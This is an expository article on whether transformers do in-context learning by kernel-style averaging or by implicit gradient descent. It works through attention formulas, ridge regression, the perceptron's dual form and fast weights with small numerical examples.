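# In-context learning as kernel regression or implicit gradient descent

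## What are in-context learning, attention, kernel regression and gradient descent?

In-context learning is a model's use of examples in its prompt to do a task on a new input. A model usually gets better at a task through further training, which adjusts numbers called weights. In in-context learning, the examples improve the model's answer without changing its weights.

Researchers explain this in two main ways, both based on statistical methods much older than language models. One explanation is that the model compares the new case with the examples and averages their answers, which is a form of kernel regression. The other is that it fits a small model to the examples, for instance by gradient descent, and applies that model to the new case.

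### Learning from a prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the term popular. Their paper introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, and showed it picking up many tasks from a few worked cases. A short prompt of this kind, which Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, use as their illustration, runs

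maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

and the model continues with "dog". Nothing in the prompt names the task. The finished pairs are the context examples, each made of an input and a label. "Chien" is the test input, the one whose label the model must predict.

Brown and colleagues called this the few-shot setting and typically used 10 to 100 examples, about as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. One-shot prompts have a single example, and zero-shot prompts have only an instruction. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which takes thousands of labelled examples and changes the weights. On a toy task of removing random symbols from a word, GPT-3's accuracy rose as the prompt got longer.

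In a footnote, Brown and colleagues said that their terms were meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from scratch while reading the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. Later writers have often been less careful. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, presents in-context learning simply as learning that happens during inference (while the trained model is in use).

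Translation is a poor test of the difference, since GPT-3 had seen plenty of French. Garg and colleagues therefore swapped words for numbers. Their prompts have the form

$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_n, y_n, x)$$

where some function $f$ produces every label, $y_i = f(x_i)$, and the model must predict $f(x)$. With one-dimensional inputs, such a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) followed by a lone 4, and the right answer would be 8. In their basic experiment each input was a list of 20 random numbers and $f$ was linear, so that $y = w \cdot x$ for a list of coefficients $w$. They drew a fresh $w$ for every prompt. They then trained a small transformer on nothing but these sequences, for 500,000 updates on batches of 64 prompts, and tested it on functions it had never met.

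A model of this kind is a regression-trained transformer, as opposed to a language model trained on text. It has two advantages for research. First, the experimenter knows the exact answer and can compare the model's predictions with those of any statistical method applied to the same examples. Second, the weights are fixed at test time and $w$ is new, so any information the model extracts about $w$ must be computed during the forward pass, the single run of computation from prompt to prediction.

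### Tokens, layers and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a numerical prompt, the token can hold the numbers directly. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer takes in the whole sequence of vectors and outputs a sequence of the same length.

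A standard layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. A small feed-forward network, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so a layer revises a token's vector instead of replacing it.

For attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices that it acquired in training. The results are the token's query, its key and its value. To update one token, the layer takes that token's query $q$, scores it against the keys $k_1, \ldots, k_n$ of the tokens it can draw on (in a language model, the token itself and those before it), and mixes their values $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ according to the scores. Softmax attention, the standard kind, does it this way:

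$$\text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}\; v_i$$

The dot product $q \cdot k_i$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. $d$ is the number of entries in each key. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a range where its output barely changes as the scores change, which slows training.

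Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a small numerical example. A database holds the value 10 under the key 2 and the value 20 under the key 5. An ordinary look-up for the key 4 finds nothing. A soft look-up scores every key, here by minus its squared distance from the query, which gives −4 and −1. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the weighted average of the values is about 19.5. Multiplying the scores by a large number puts nearly all the weight on the closest key, while shrinking them towards zero moves the result towards a plain average.

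To connect this with in-context learning, suppose that each token holds one complete context example. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup in most of its experiments. If the keys carry the inputs $x_i$, the values carry the labels $y_i$, and the query carries the test input, then the layer's output is a sum of the labels, each multiplied by its label weight. In a language model, one example may spread over many tokens, and the keys, values and queries may not divide the information this way.

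Much of the theory concerns a simpler variant, linear attention, which leaves out the softmax:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Linear attention was originally developed for speed. Softmax attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, noticed that the sum can be regrouped if the exponential is removed. The layer then keeps a running sum of the products $v_i k_i^\top$ in a single matrix of fixed size and multiplies that matrix by the query to produce each output, so computation grows only linearly with length.

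Unlike the formula above, their version first passes queries and keys through a function that keeps the scores positive, and it still divides by the total score. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) explain in *Test-time regression* that later researchers often dropped the division because it made training unstable. In the bare dot-product form, unlike in softmax attention, the label weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Doubling the query also doubles the output, whereas in softmax attention it only makes the average more selective.

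### Fitting a line: least squares, ridge regression and the gradient step

Regression means predicting a number from an input on the basis of known examples. The simplest model for it is linear: choose weights $w$ and predict $w \cdot x$. (These are the weights of the small linear model, a handful of numbers, and not those of the transformer.) A common measure of how badly a given $w$ does on $n$ examples is the squared-error loss,

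$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Least squares picks the $w$ that makes this as small as possible. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and $y$ the list of labels, the answer is $w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$, provided the inverse exists. It does not exist when there are fewer examples than input dimensions, because many different $w$ then fit the examples perfectly. The usual choice is the shortest of them.

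Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad \text{with solution} \quad w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse now always exists. The penalty also guards against chasing noise in the labels. If both the noise and the true weights come from bell curves centred on zero, the best possible choice of $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights, and ridge regression with that $\lambda$ has the lowest expected error of any method.

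Both formulas jump straight to the answer. Gradient descent gets there by degrees. It starts from some $w$, often zero, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most reduces the loss. One gradient step on the squared-error loss is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

The bracketed term is the current error on example $i$, so an example that $w$ already fits contributes nothing. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With a small enough $\eta$, repeated steps starting from $w = 0$ approach the least-squares solution.

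These methods can make very different predictions, as with the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and the test input 4. Least squares finds $w = 2$ and predicts 8. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ shrinks $w$ to about 1.87 and predicts 7.47. A single gradient step from zero with $\eta = 0.1$ gives $w \approx 0.93$ and predicts 3.73, while ten steps predict 7.99. So saying that a model does gradient descent is nearly the same as saying that it does least squares only if it takes many steps.

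"Gradient descent" can refer to two different processes here. Engineers use gradient descent to train the transformer, over hundreds of thousands of updates, and they finish before anybody writes the prompt. The disputed gradient descent would happen later, inside the forward pass. It would change a small predictor $w$, called the implicit model, which exists only in the transformer's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

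### Kernels: averaging and solving

A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. A standard choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$K(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which equals one when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls.

A kernel smoother uses these scores to average labels. The standard case is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which two statisticians proposed independently in 1964:

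$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, K(x, x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x, x_i)}$$

With a tiny bandwidth, the smoother returns the label of the nearest example, and with a huge one it returns the mean of all the labels. On the prompt above, with $\sigma = 1$, it predicts about 5.58. The labels lie on a line that gives 8 for the query, but no bandwidth could bring the prediction above 6, because a weighted average of 2, 4 and 6 cannot exceed the largest label.

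Once someone has chosen the kernel, a kernel smoother has no loss to minimise and no coefficients to find. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani, 2025) compares the smoother's weights with attention weights and stresses that the smoother only averages the responses. It also notes that the smoother measures similarity by plain distance between inputs, while a transformer learns its measure of similarity in training.

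Kernel ridge regression uses a kernel too, but it is ridge regression carried out in the kernel's feature space. The idea is that many kernels (the positive definite ones) are dot products in disguise: $K(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$, where $\phi$ turns an input into a longer, possibly infinite, list of features. A model that is linear in the features can be a curve in the original input. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe the method as a search for a smooth function with a small mean squared error on the observations. Its prediction is

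$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the $n \times n$ table of similarities between the context examples themselves. The same formula appears in *Connections and Equivalences between the Nyström Method and Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2021) with $n\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$, because the squared errors there are averaged instead of summed. With the plain dot product as kernel, it gives exactly the predictions of ordinary ridge regression.

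Both predictors add up one kernel term per example, but they multiply the kernel by different things. The smoother uses the example's own label, then divides the whole sum by a common factor. Kernel ridge regression uses $\alpha_i$, and finding the $\alpha_i$ means solving $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns that involve every label and the similarity between every pair of examples.

Repeating an example shows how the smoother and kernel ridge regression differ. Suppose one example is at 0 with label 0, another is at 2 with label 1, the kernel is Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, and the test input is 1, halfway between them. The smoother returns 0.5. If the second example is pasted into the prompt nine more times, the smoother returns 10/11, or about 0.91, because the ten copies together get ten times the weight of the first example. Kernel ridge regression with a penalty close to zero returns about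 0.53 in both cases. It misses 0.5 because its label weights need not sum to one. The ten copies have identical rows in the table $\mathbf{K}$, so solving the equations divides a single point's influence among them.

Both methods are commonly called "kernel regression". A claim that transformers perform kernel regression may therefore mean that they average labels without fitting anything, or that they solve a fitting problem in a feature space. The second is much closer to what people mean by learning.

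### The dispute

People have described the same attention layer as a look-up over examples and as a learning algorithm. In the first description, the layer finds examples similar to the test input and combines their labels. *Dive into Deep Learning* teaches attention this way, and shows that the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with a strictly positive kernel is softmax attention with the logarithm of the kernel as its score. In the second, the layer fits a model to the examples and applies it to the test input. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) hypothesized that transformers encode small models in their activations and update them as new examples appear, and von Oswald and colleagues argued that the update is gradient descent. In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues also grant that a single attention layer taking one gradient step from zero is a kernel smoother, but they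 consider the smoothing view too narrow for deeper models. Wang and colleagues call softmax attention a "continuous-valued lookup table" and derive it as a form of regression, which works because a weighted average is also the constant with the smallest weighted squared error. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) treats both linear and softmax attention as retrieval by regression, using a linear model for linear attention and a kernel smoother for softmax attention. The disagreement is over whether one of these descriptions captures what a trained transformer does with its examples, or whether both describe the same calculation.

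## How can one attention layer be both a kernel smoother and a gradient step?

For a single layer of linear attention, the two descriptions are the same calculation. One gradient step from zero weights gives a prediction that is a sum over the context examples, and linear attention computes that same sum. The sum can be read as either a fitted model or a look-up, depending on how its terms are grouped.

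### One sum, two ways to bracket it

Suppose that the implicit model's weights start at zero. It then predicts zero for everything, so its error on each example is simply the whole label, and one gradient step on the squared-error loss takes the weights to $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. Their prediction for a test input $x$ is

$$\hat{y}(x) \;=\; \Big(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,\Big(\frac{\eta}{n}\, x_i \cdot x\Big)$$

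The middle expression describes learning. It combines the examples into one weight vector, then applies that vector to the test input. The right-hand expression describes retrieval. It compares the test input with each example and sums the labels, weighted by similarity. This is a kernel smoother with the dot product as its kernel, except that the sum is not divided by the total similarity. The two expressions are exactly equal by the distributive law.

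Take two context examples, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with label 1 and $x_2 = (1, 1)$ with label 3, the test input $(1, -1)$, and $\eta = 1$. The fitted weights are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,1\cdot(1,0) + 3\cdot(1,1)\,\big] = (2,\ 1.5)$$

and the prediction is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. For the kernel version, the dot products of the test input with the two examples are 1 and 0. Halving them gives label weights of 0.5 and 0, and $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 3$ is again 0.5. (It isn't a good prediction. The weights $(1, 2)$ fit both examples exactly and give −1, which further steps would approach.)

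Neither name fits perfectly. A Nadaraya-Watson smoother would divide by the total similarity, here 1, and predict 1. With the test input $(-1, 0)$, both label weights are −0.5 and the prediction is −2, although both labels are positive. Linear models often predict a negative value from positive labels, but a weighted average cannot. One gradient step from zero is also a very weak fit. Each label weight depends only on that example's input and the test input, not on the other examples, so a repeated example counts double, as it does in a smoother.

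The sum also doesn't determine which loss the step reduces. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) list the plain additive update as a gradient step on a loss other than squared error: the negative dot product of label and prediction, which contains no error term. At zero weights, its gradient matches that of squared error up to scale. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) finds that linear attention can also take a gradient step on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. So even if we accept the learning description, we can't tell from one layer's output that the layer does least squares.

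### Building the step into a layer

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down attention matrices that carry out this step. Each token stacks an input on top of its label, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. In block form, with the upper row and left column for inputs and the lower row and right column for labels, the matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\, I$$

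where $W_0$ holds the implicit model's starting weights.

The key and query matrices keep the input and blank out the label, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix does the opposite. It blanks out the input and puts $W_0 x_i - y_i$ in the label slot, which is the starting model's prediction minus the true label. With $W_0 = 0$ this is just $-y_i$. The projection matrix $P$, which multiplies the summed values before the layer adds them to the token, supplies the learning rate. Altogether, the layer changes each token as follows:

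$$\begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ y_j \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ y_j - \Delta W x_j \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\, x_i^\top$$

$\Delta W$ is exactly the change that a gradient step would make to the weights. But no weights change here. The layer changes the labels. That comes to the same thing for the loss, because

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x_i - y_i \;=\; W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

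A gradient step changes the model's prediction for each input. Subtracting that change from the input's label gives the same error as updating the model, so one can keep the model fixed and update the labels instead.

In the two-example problem the tokens are $(1, 0, 1)$, $(1, 1, 3)$ and, for the test input, $(1, -1, 0)$, with a zero where the label would go. The layer does this to them:

| Token | Label slot before | Layer adds | Label slot after |
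|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = (1, 0)$ | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| $x_2 = (1, 1)$ | 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| test input $(1, -1)$ | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The weights $(2, 1.5)$ predict 2 and 3.5 for the two context examples. These predictions are too high by 1 and 0.5, so the label slots now hold −1 and −0.5. The loss has fallen from 2.5 to about 0.31. The test token holds the negative of the prediction, so a final multiplication by −1 gives 0.5.

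The vector $(2, 1.5)$ does not appear in the table. An experimenter could recover it by using $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as test inputs, which produce 2 and 1.5. But this would not favour the learning description, because the kernel formula gives the same two numbers.

When gradient descent starts at zero, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) gives a simpler construction. The value matrix has a single nonzero entry, the learning rate, in the corner that acts on the label, and a read-out vector selects the label slot from the result. The output then has the correct sign without a final sign change.

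The output depends only on the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$, so many other choices of the individual matrices give the same result. If the part of $W_K^\top W_Q$ that acts on inputs is a matrix $M$ instead of the identity, the score becomes $x_i^\top M x$. This changes the measure of similarity in the retrieval description and preconditions the gradient step in the learning description, so that the step moves further in some directions than in others. Mahankali and colleagues show that a step of this kind is the best that one such layer can do when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Whether training arrives at any of these matrices is a separate, empirical question.

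### When the conditions fail

The identity relies on four conditions: the implicit model starts at zero, it takes one gradient step, the attention has no softmax, and each token holds both an input and its label.

**Nonzero starting weights.** From a general starting point $w_0$, one step predicts

$$\hat{y}(x) = w_0 \cdot x + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)(x_i \cdot x)$$

The prediction is now a baseline plus a kernel sum of errors instead of labels. With $w_0 = (0, 1)$ in the two-example problem, the baseline for the test input is −1 and the errors on the examples are 1 and 2. Weighting these errors by 0.5 and 0, the same weights used for the labels before, gives a correction of 0.5 and a final prediction of −0.5.

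An attention layer has trouble supplying that baseline. Von Oswald and colleagues assume that the test token arrives with $-W_0 x$ already in its label slot. If the slot holds a zero, as it usually does in these experiments, something else has to provide the starting prediction. In *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) worked out how much accuracy is lost without one on regression problems whose true weights vary around a nonzero average, which a sensible learner would use as its starting point.

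With $M$ context examples, adding an MLP without nonlinearities after a linear attention layer lowers the best achievable expected squared error by at least $\frac{2}{3(M+1)}$ times the mean squared prediction of the average weights. The MLP helps because it can compute a baseline from the test token's input and add it to the prediction. The best blocks with an MLP amount to one gradient step from a learned starting point.

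Adding attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer) doesn't make up for the missing baseline. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied the same situation in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* and report an error that extra heads cannot remove. They trace it to the initial guess in the test token.

A second gradient step starts from model weights that already depend on every example, so the prediction errors it uses also depend on every example. The weight each label gets in the prediction then begins to reflect how similar the examples are to each other.

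Applying a softmax (without the usual scaling) to the scores 1 and 0 from the two-example problem gives label weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 and changes the prediction from 0.5 to about 1.54. The layer now computes a true weighted average of the labels, so the retrieval description fits better, but an ordinary gradient step on a linear model no longer matches the layer's output.

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, recover a gradient step by changing the model. The exponential of a dot product is a kernel with its own features $\phi$, so a softmax layer gives the same output as one gradient step on a model that is linear in those features. The loss is again a dot product rather than a squared error, and it contains the softmax's denominator, which Ren and Liu treat as a constant. But the denominator depends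 on the test input, so, unlike in ordinary training, each test input has its own loss, or equivalently its own learning rate. *Softmax ≥ Linear* gives a similar account for classification, with a kernel gradient step whose learning rate adapts to the context.

Softmax and linear attention give the same output when the inputs are drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, the labels are linear in the inputs, and the prompt is infinitely long. Weighting the examples by $\exp(x_i \cdot q)$ then shifts the average input in proportion to $q$, which makes the softmax average of the labels equal to the linear-attention average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot q)$. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this limit to extend results about training linear attention to softmax attention. The two averages are not guaranteed to be equal in short prompts, such as those with two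 or twenty examples.

The sum multiplies $y_i$ by $x_i \cdot x$, so a single token must supply both the key $x_i$ and the value $y_i$. Mahankali and colleagues note that when inputs and labels are in separate tokens, the layer also computes scores between pairs of labels and between labels and inputs, which have no counterpart in the gradient step.

Von Oswald and colleagues show that an earlier attention layer can fix this. If each token also carries a marker of its position, the earlier layer can copy the label from the token after each input into the input's own token. The next layer then receives each input and its label together. Because the copying takes up a layer, the two-layer model they trained on separated tokens matched one gradient step, not two. They couldn't get it to train with linear attention throughout, and had to put a softmax in the copying layer.

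### An older result: the dual form

The algebra is much older than transformers. In 1964 Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer showed that the perceptron, an early linear classifier, has two equivalent forms. The primal form stores a weight vector, while the dual form stores the training examples and compares each new input with them. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, restated the result in terms of attention and said that none of the mathematics was new.

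They considered any linear layer, in any network, that engineers have trained by gradient descent. Each training update adds a product $e_t x_t^\top$ to the layer's weights, where $x_t$ is the input to the layer and $e_t$ is the error signal that training sends back to it, scaled by the learning rate. After $T$ updates, the layer's output for a new input $x$ is therefore

$$W x \;=\; W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

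The sum is linear attention over the entire training history, with the old inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. If the new input is orthogonal to every old input, the sum is zero and training has had no effect on the output.

Unlike the one-step identity, the dual form holds for any number of updates, because its values are error signals rather than labels. An example used ten times in training fills ten slots, usually with a different error signal in each. One can therefore use the dual form to write a long training run as a look-up, but finding the error signals still requires doing the run.

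Irie and colleagues applied the dual form to an ordinary image classifier. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for 3,000 updates of 128 images, and recorded the inputs to every layer, 384,000 slots in all. For each test image, they added up the attention weights by digit. When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the largest total in the last layer was the right one about 85% of the time. When the network made a mistake, the digit with the largest total matched its wrong answer about 60% of the time. These totals leave out the error signals, so they only partly account for the output, but they show that the network's answers track the similarity of the test image to past training images.

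The digit classifier learned by gradient descent, yet its layers are also exactly equivalent to look-ups over their training data. In the dispute over in-context learning, then, being able to write a calculation as attention over examples is not evidence against learning. Conversely, a system that only stored pairs and compared keys could be mistaken for a trained linear layer.

### Fast weights: storing the sum or storing the examples

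A second line of ancestry runs through fast weights, which are network weights that change while the network processes an input. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system of two networks. Ordinary training shapes the slow one, and the slow one then produces changes to the weights of the fast one at every step of a sequence. Each change is the product of two vectors, today called a value and a key:

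$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_t\, q_t$$

*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) observed that a fast weight matrix of this type, with gradual decay, is equivalent to attending to past vectors weighted by their dot product with the current one. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, then established the formal equivalence with linear attention, and von Oswald and colleagues built their gradient step on that work. The correspondence also appears in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026), by Liu, Elflein and colleagues, which starts from the known result that a layer that trains a linear model on its input, initialized at zero, is linear attention.

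In the two-example problem, the fast weights are the running sum of label times input. The sum is $(1, 0)$ after the first example and $(4, 3)$ after the second. Halving the final sum gives the fitted weights $(2, 1.5)$. A layer that works this way can discard each example after adding it to the sum, whereas the usual form of attention keeps all the keys and values.

The sum and the list give identical outputs but need different amounts of memory and computation. With 1,000 examples that each have 20 input numbers and one label, the sum takes up 20 numbers and the list takes up 21,000. A new prediction takes 20 multiplications with the sum and about 21,000 with the list. For short prompts, the list can take less memory. If keys and values have 128 entries each, the sum is a matrix with 16,384 entries from the start, and the list only reaches that size at 64 tokens.

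Engineers can run the same trained linear-attention model either way, and in training they commonly mix the two because the list version is easier to compute in parallel. This makes it hard to settle the dispute by asking whether the fitted weights exist inside the model. Both modes use the same trained parameters and make the same predictions, but only one of them ever computes the vector $(4, 3)$ and holds it in memory.

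The sum doesn't record which examples produced it. A prompt with the examples $(1, 0)$ labelled 4 and $(0, 1)$ labelled 3 also adds up to $(4, 3)$, so linear attention makes the same prediction for every test input after either prompt. The list distinguishes the two prompts, but dot-product attention doesn't use the difference. Irie and Gershman conclude that without the softmax, even a list that grows forever is no more powerful than the fixed-size matrix. The softmax changes this because it can pick out one key sharply from many. It also prevents the regrouping, because the exponential's feature list is infinite and no finite matrix can hold the sum exactly. Random features can approximate it, but Irie and Gershman report that these approximations do poorly in practice.

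Examples also interfere with each other. If the test input is $x_1 = (1, 0)$, the prediction is 2, but only 0.5 comes from that example's own label and the other 1.5 comes from the other example. Only mutually orthogonal keys avoid this, and a 20-dimensional space has at most 20 of them. *SWGDN* (2026), a paper on linear-attention architectures, also points out that the additive rule adds each entry without accounting for what the memory already returns for its key, so repeated or conflicting entries accumulate.

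Keeping the full list wouldn't prevent the interference as long as the comparison is a dot product. Irie and colleagues saw this when they trained their digit classifier on a second task, classifying pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits dropped from 97% to 45%, even though every digit was still in the list in the dual form. In one case, the network misclassified a handwritten 1 as a 3 because the image also matched many pictures of dresses, which were labeled 3 in the clothing data.

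A small fixed memory is enough for the one-step prediction. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks with a constant-size state and no attention layer also learn to take this gradient step, and that they store it more compactly than the hand-built version does. For harder retrieval, some designers combine two kinds of storage, as in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025), which pairs a fast weight matrix with a conventional list of keys and values.

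Another remedy is to change what the layer writes. Under the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960 that Schlag and colleagues brought into linear attention, the layer first computes what the current matrix returns for the new key and then stores only the difference from the new value:

$$r_t = v_t - W_{t-1} k_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\, r_t k_t^\top$$

This is a gradient step on the squared error for the newest pair, with learning rate $\beta_t$, starting from the current weights instead of from zero, so the update the layer stores for each example depends on the examples before it.

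## What changes when several layers are stacked?

In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the first layer of linear attention replaces each context example's label with the error that remains after one gradient step. The second layer updates these errors in the same way, which amounts to a second gradient step, so $K$ layers carry out $K$ steps.

### The two-example problem after a second step

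After the first layer, the prediction for the test input $(1, -1)$ was 0.5, and the errors on the two context examples were −1 and −0.5. The second layer uses the same dot products as the first, so it weights these errors by 0.5 and 0, which lowers the prediction from 0.5 to 0. In the learning description, this step changes the fitted weights from $(2, 1.5)$ to $(1.25, 1.25)$.

(From the second layer on, the test token's own label slot holds a guess instead of a zero. The layer has to leave that token out of its sum, or it would treat the guess as an error on one more example.)

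Taken alone, the second layer is just as much a look-up as the first. But it looks up errors, and every error depends on every label. To see what the two layers do together, we can write each error in terms of the original labels and collect everything that multiplies $y_i$. The label weight on example $i$ after two steps is

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\Big[\,2\,(x_i \cdot x) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot x_j)(x_j \cdot x)\Big]$$

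The first term is the similarity between the example and the test input. The second term, which is new, contains $x_i \cdot x_j$, the similarity between two context examples. It lowers the weight of an example that resembles other examples similar to the test input. If a prompt contains several copies of one example, this term begins to discount them.

For the two-example problem, the formula gives label weights of 0.75 and −0.25, so the prediction is $0.75 \cdot 1 - 0.25 \cdot 3 = 0$. The second example has zero similarity to the test input but gets a negative weight because it resembles the first example. A larger second label makes the first gradient step overshoot on the first example. The second step corrects the overshoot, which lowers the prediction for anything similar to the first example, including the test input. Any smoother with a positive kernel would give the second example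 a positive weight, and the single layer's dot-product sum would give it a weight of zero.

The prediction keeps moving in the same direction with more steps, reaching −0.81 after ten and −0.98 after twenty. It converges to −1, which is both the least-squares answer and the true value. At this limit, the label weights are 2 and −1.

Ridge regression with a penalty of 1, added to the summed squares, gives label weights of 0.6 and −0.2. It therefore predicts $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, the same as two gradient steps. The last column of this table shows what happens if the first label is 2 instead of 1:

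| Method | Weight on first label | Weight on second label | Prediction for labels 1 and 3 | Prediction for labels 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two gradient steps | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Least squares | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Two gradient steps and ridge regression now disagree. In this problem, the label weights from two gradient steps are exactly 1.25 times those from ridge regression, so the two methods agree only when the prediction is zero. With the changed label, one gradient step and exact least squares both happen to predict 1, although one gradient step has barely begun to fit the data and least squares fits it perfectly.

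The label weights are more informative, and an experimenter can measure them without examining the model's internals. Raising the first label by 1 changes each prediction by exactly the weight on that label, as the two right-hand columns show.

### Does smoothing describe only a single layer?

Von Oswald and colleagues accept the smoothing view for one layer but object that it "arises from looking only at a *single* self-attention layer". In a deeper model, each layer changes the labels that the next one works on, and together these changes reduce a squared-error loss over all the examples, whereas a smoother does not correct the labels in this way.

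Von Oswald and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear problems. Suppose the first block of the transformer contains an MLP that turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$. The attention layers that follow then take gradient steps on a model that is linear in those features, and with enough steps the model approaches the least-squares solution for the kernel $m(x) \cdot m(x')$. In the simplest version, only the first block has an MLP, so the kernel stays fixed while the errors shrink. Von Oswald and colleagues leave open what happens if later MLPs change the kernel or the labels.

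The negative label weight in the two-example problem supports them, at least against the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. Stacked layers can give an answer that no positive kernel could, and smoothing does not explain why.

But there is a reply. Ridge regression is also a weighted sum of labels. If $k(x)$ is the list of similarities between the test input and the context examples, and $\mathbf{K}$ is again the table of similarities among the examples, the kernel form of the prediction becomes

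$$\hat{y}(x) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad a(x) = (\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)^{-1} k(x)$$

The label weights $a_i(x)$ depend only on the inputs, no matter how many gradient steps are taken from zero. Statisticians call such a predictor a linear smoother, even if some of its weights are negative. So a weaker retrieval description holds at any depth, in which the model predicts a weighted sum of the context labels.

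If the weaker description is true, doubling every label must double the prediction, and the effect of changing one label cannot depend on the values of the others. Logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no labels, breaks both rules because the size of its adjustment to a label depends on the probability it already assigns to that label. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that linear-attention transformers with added ReLU layers (a simple nonlinearity) can approximate fast fitting methods for logistic regression too. The weaker description therefore doesn't cover everything a transformer could do with its examples.

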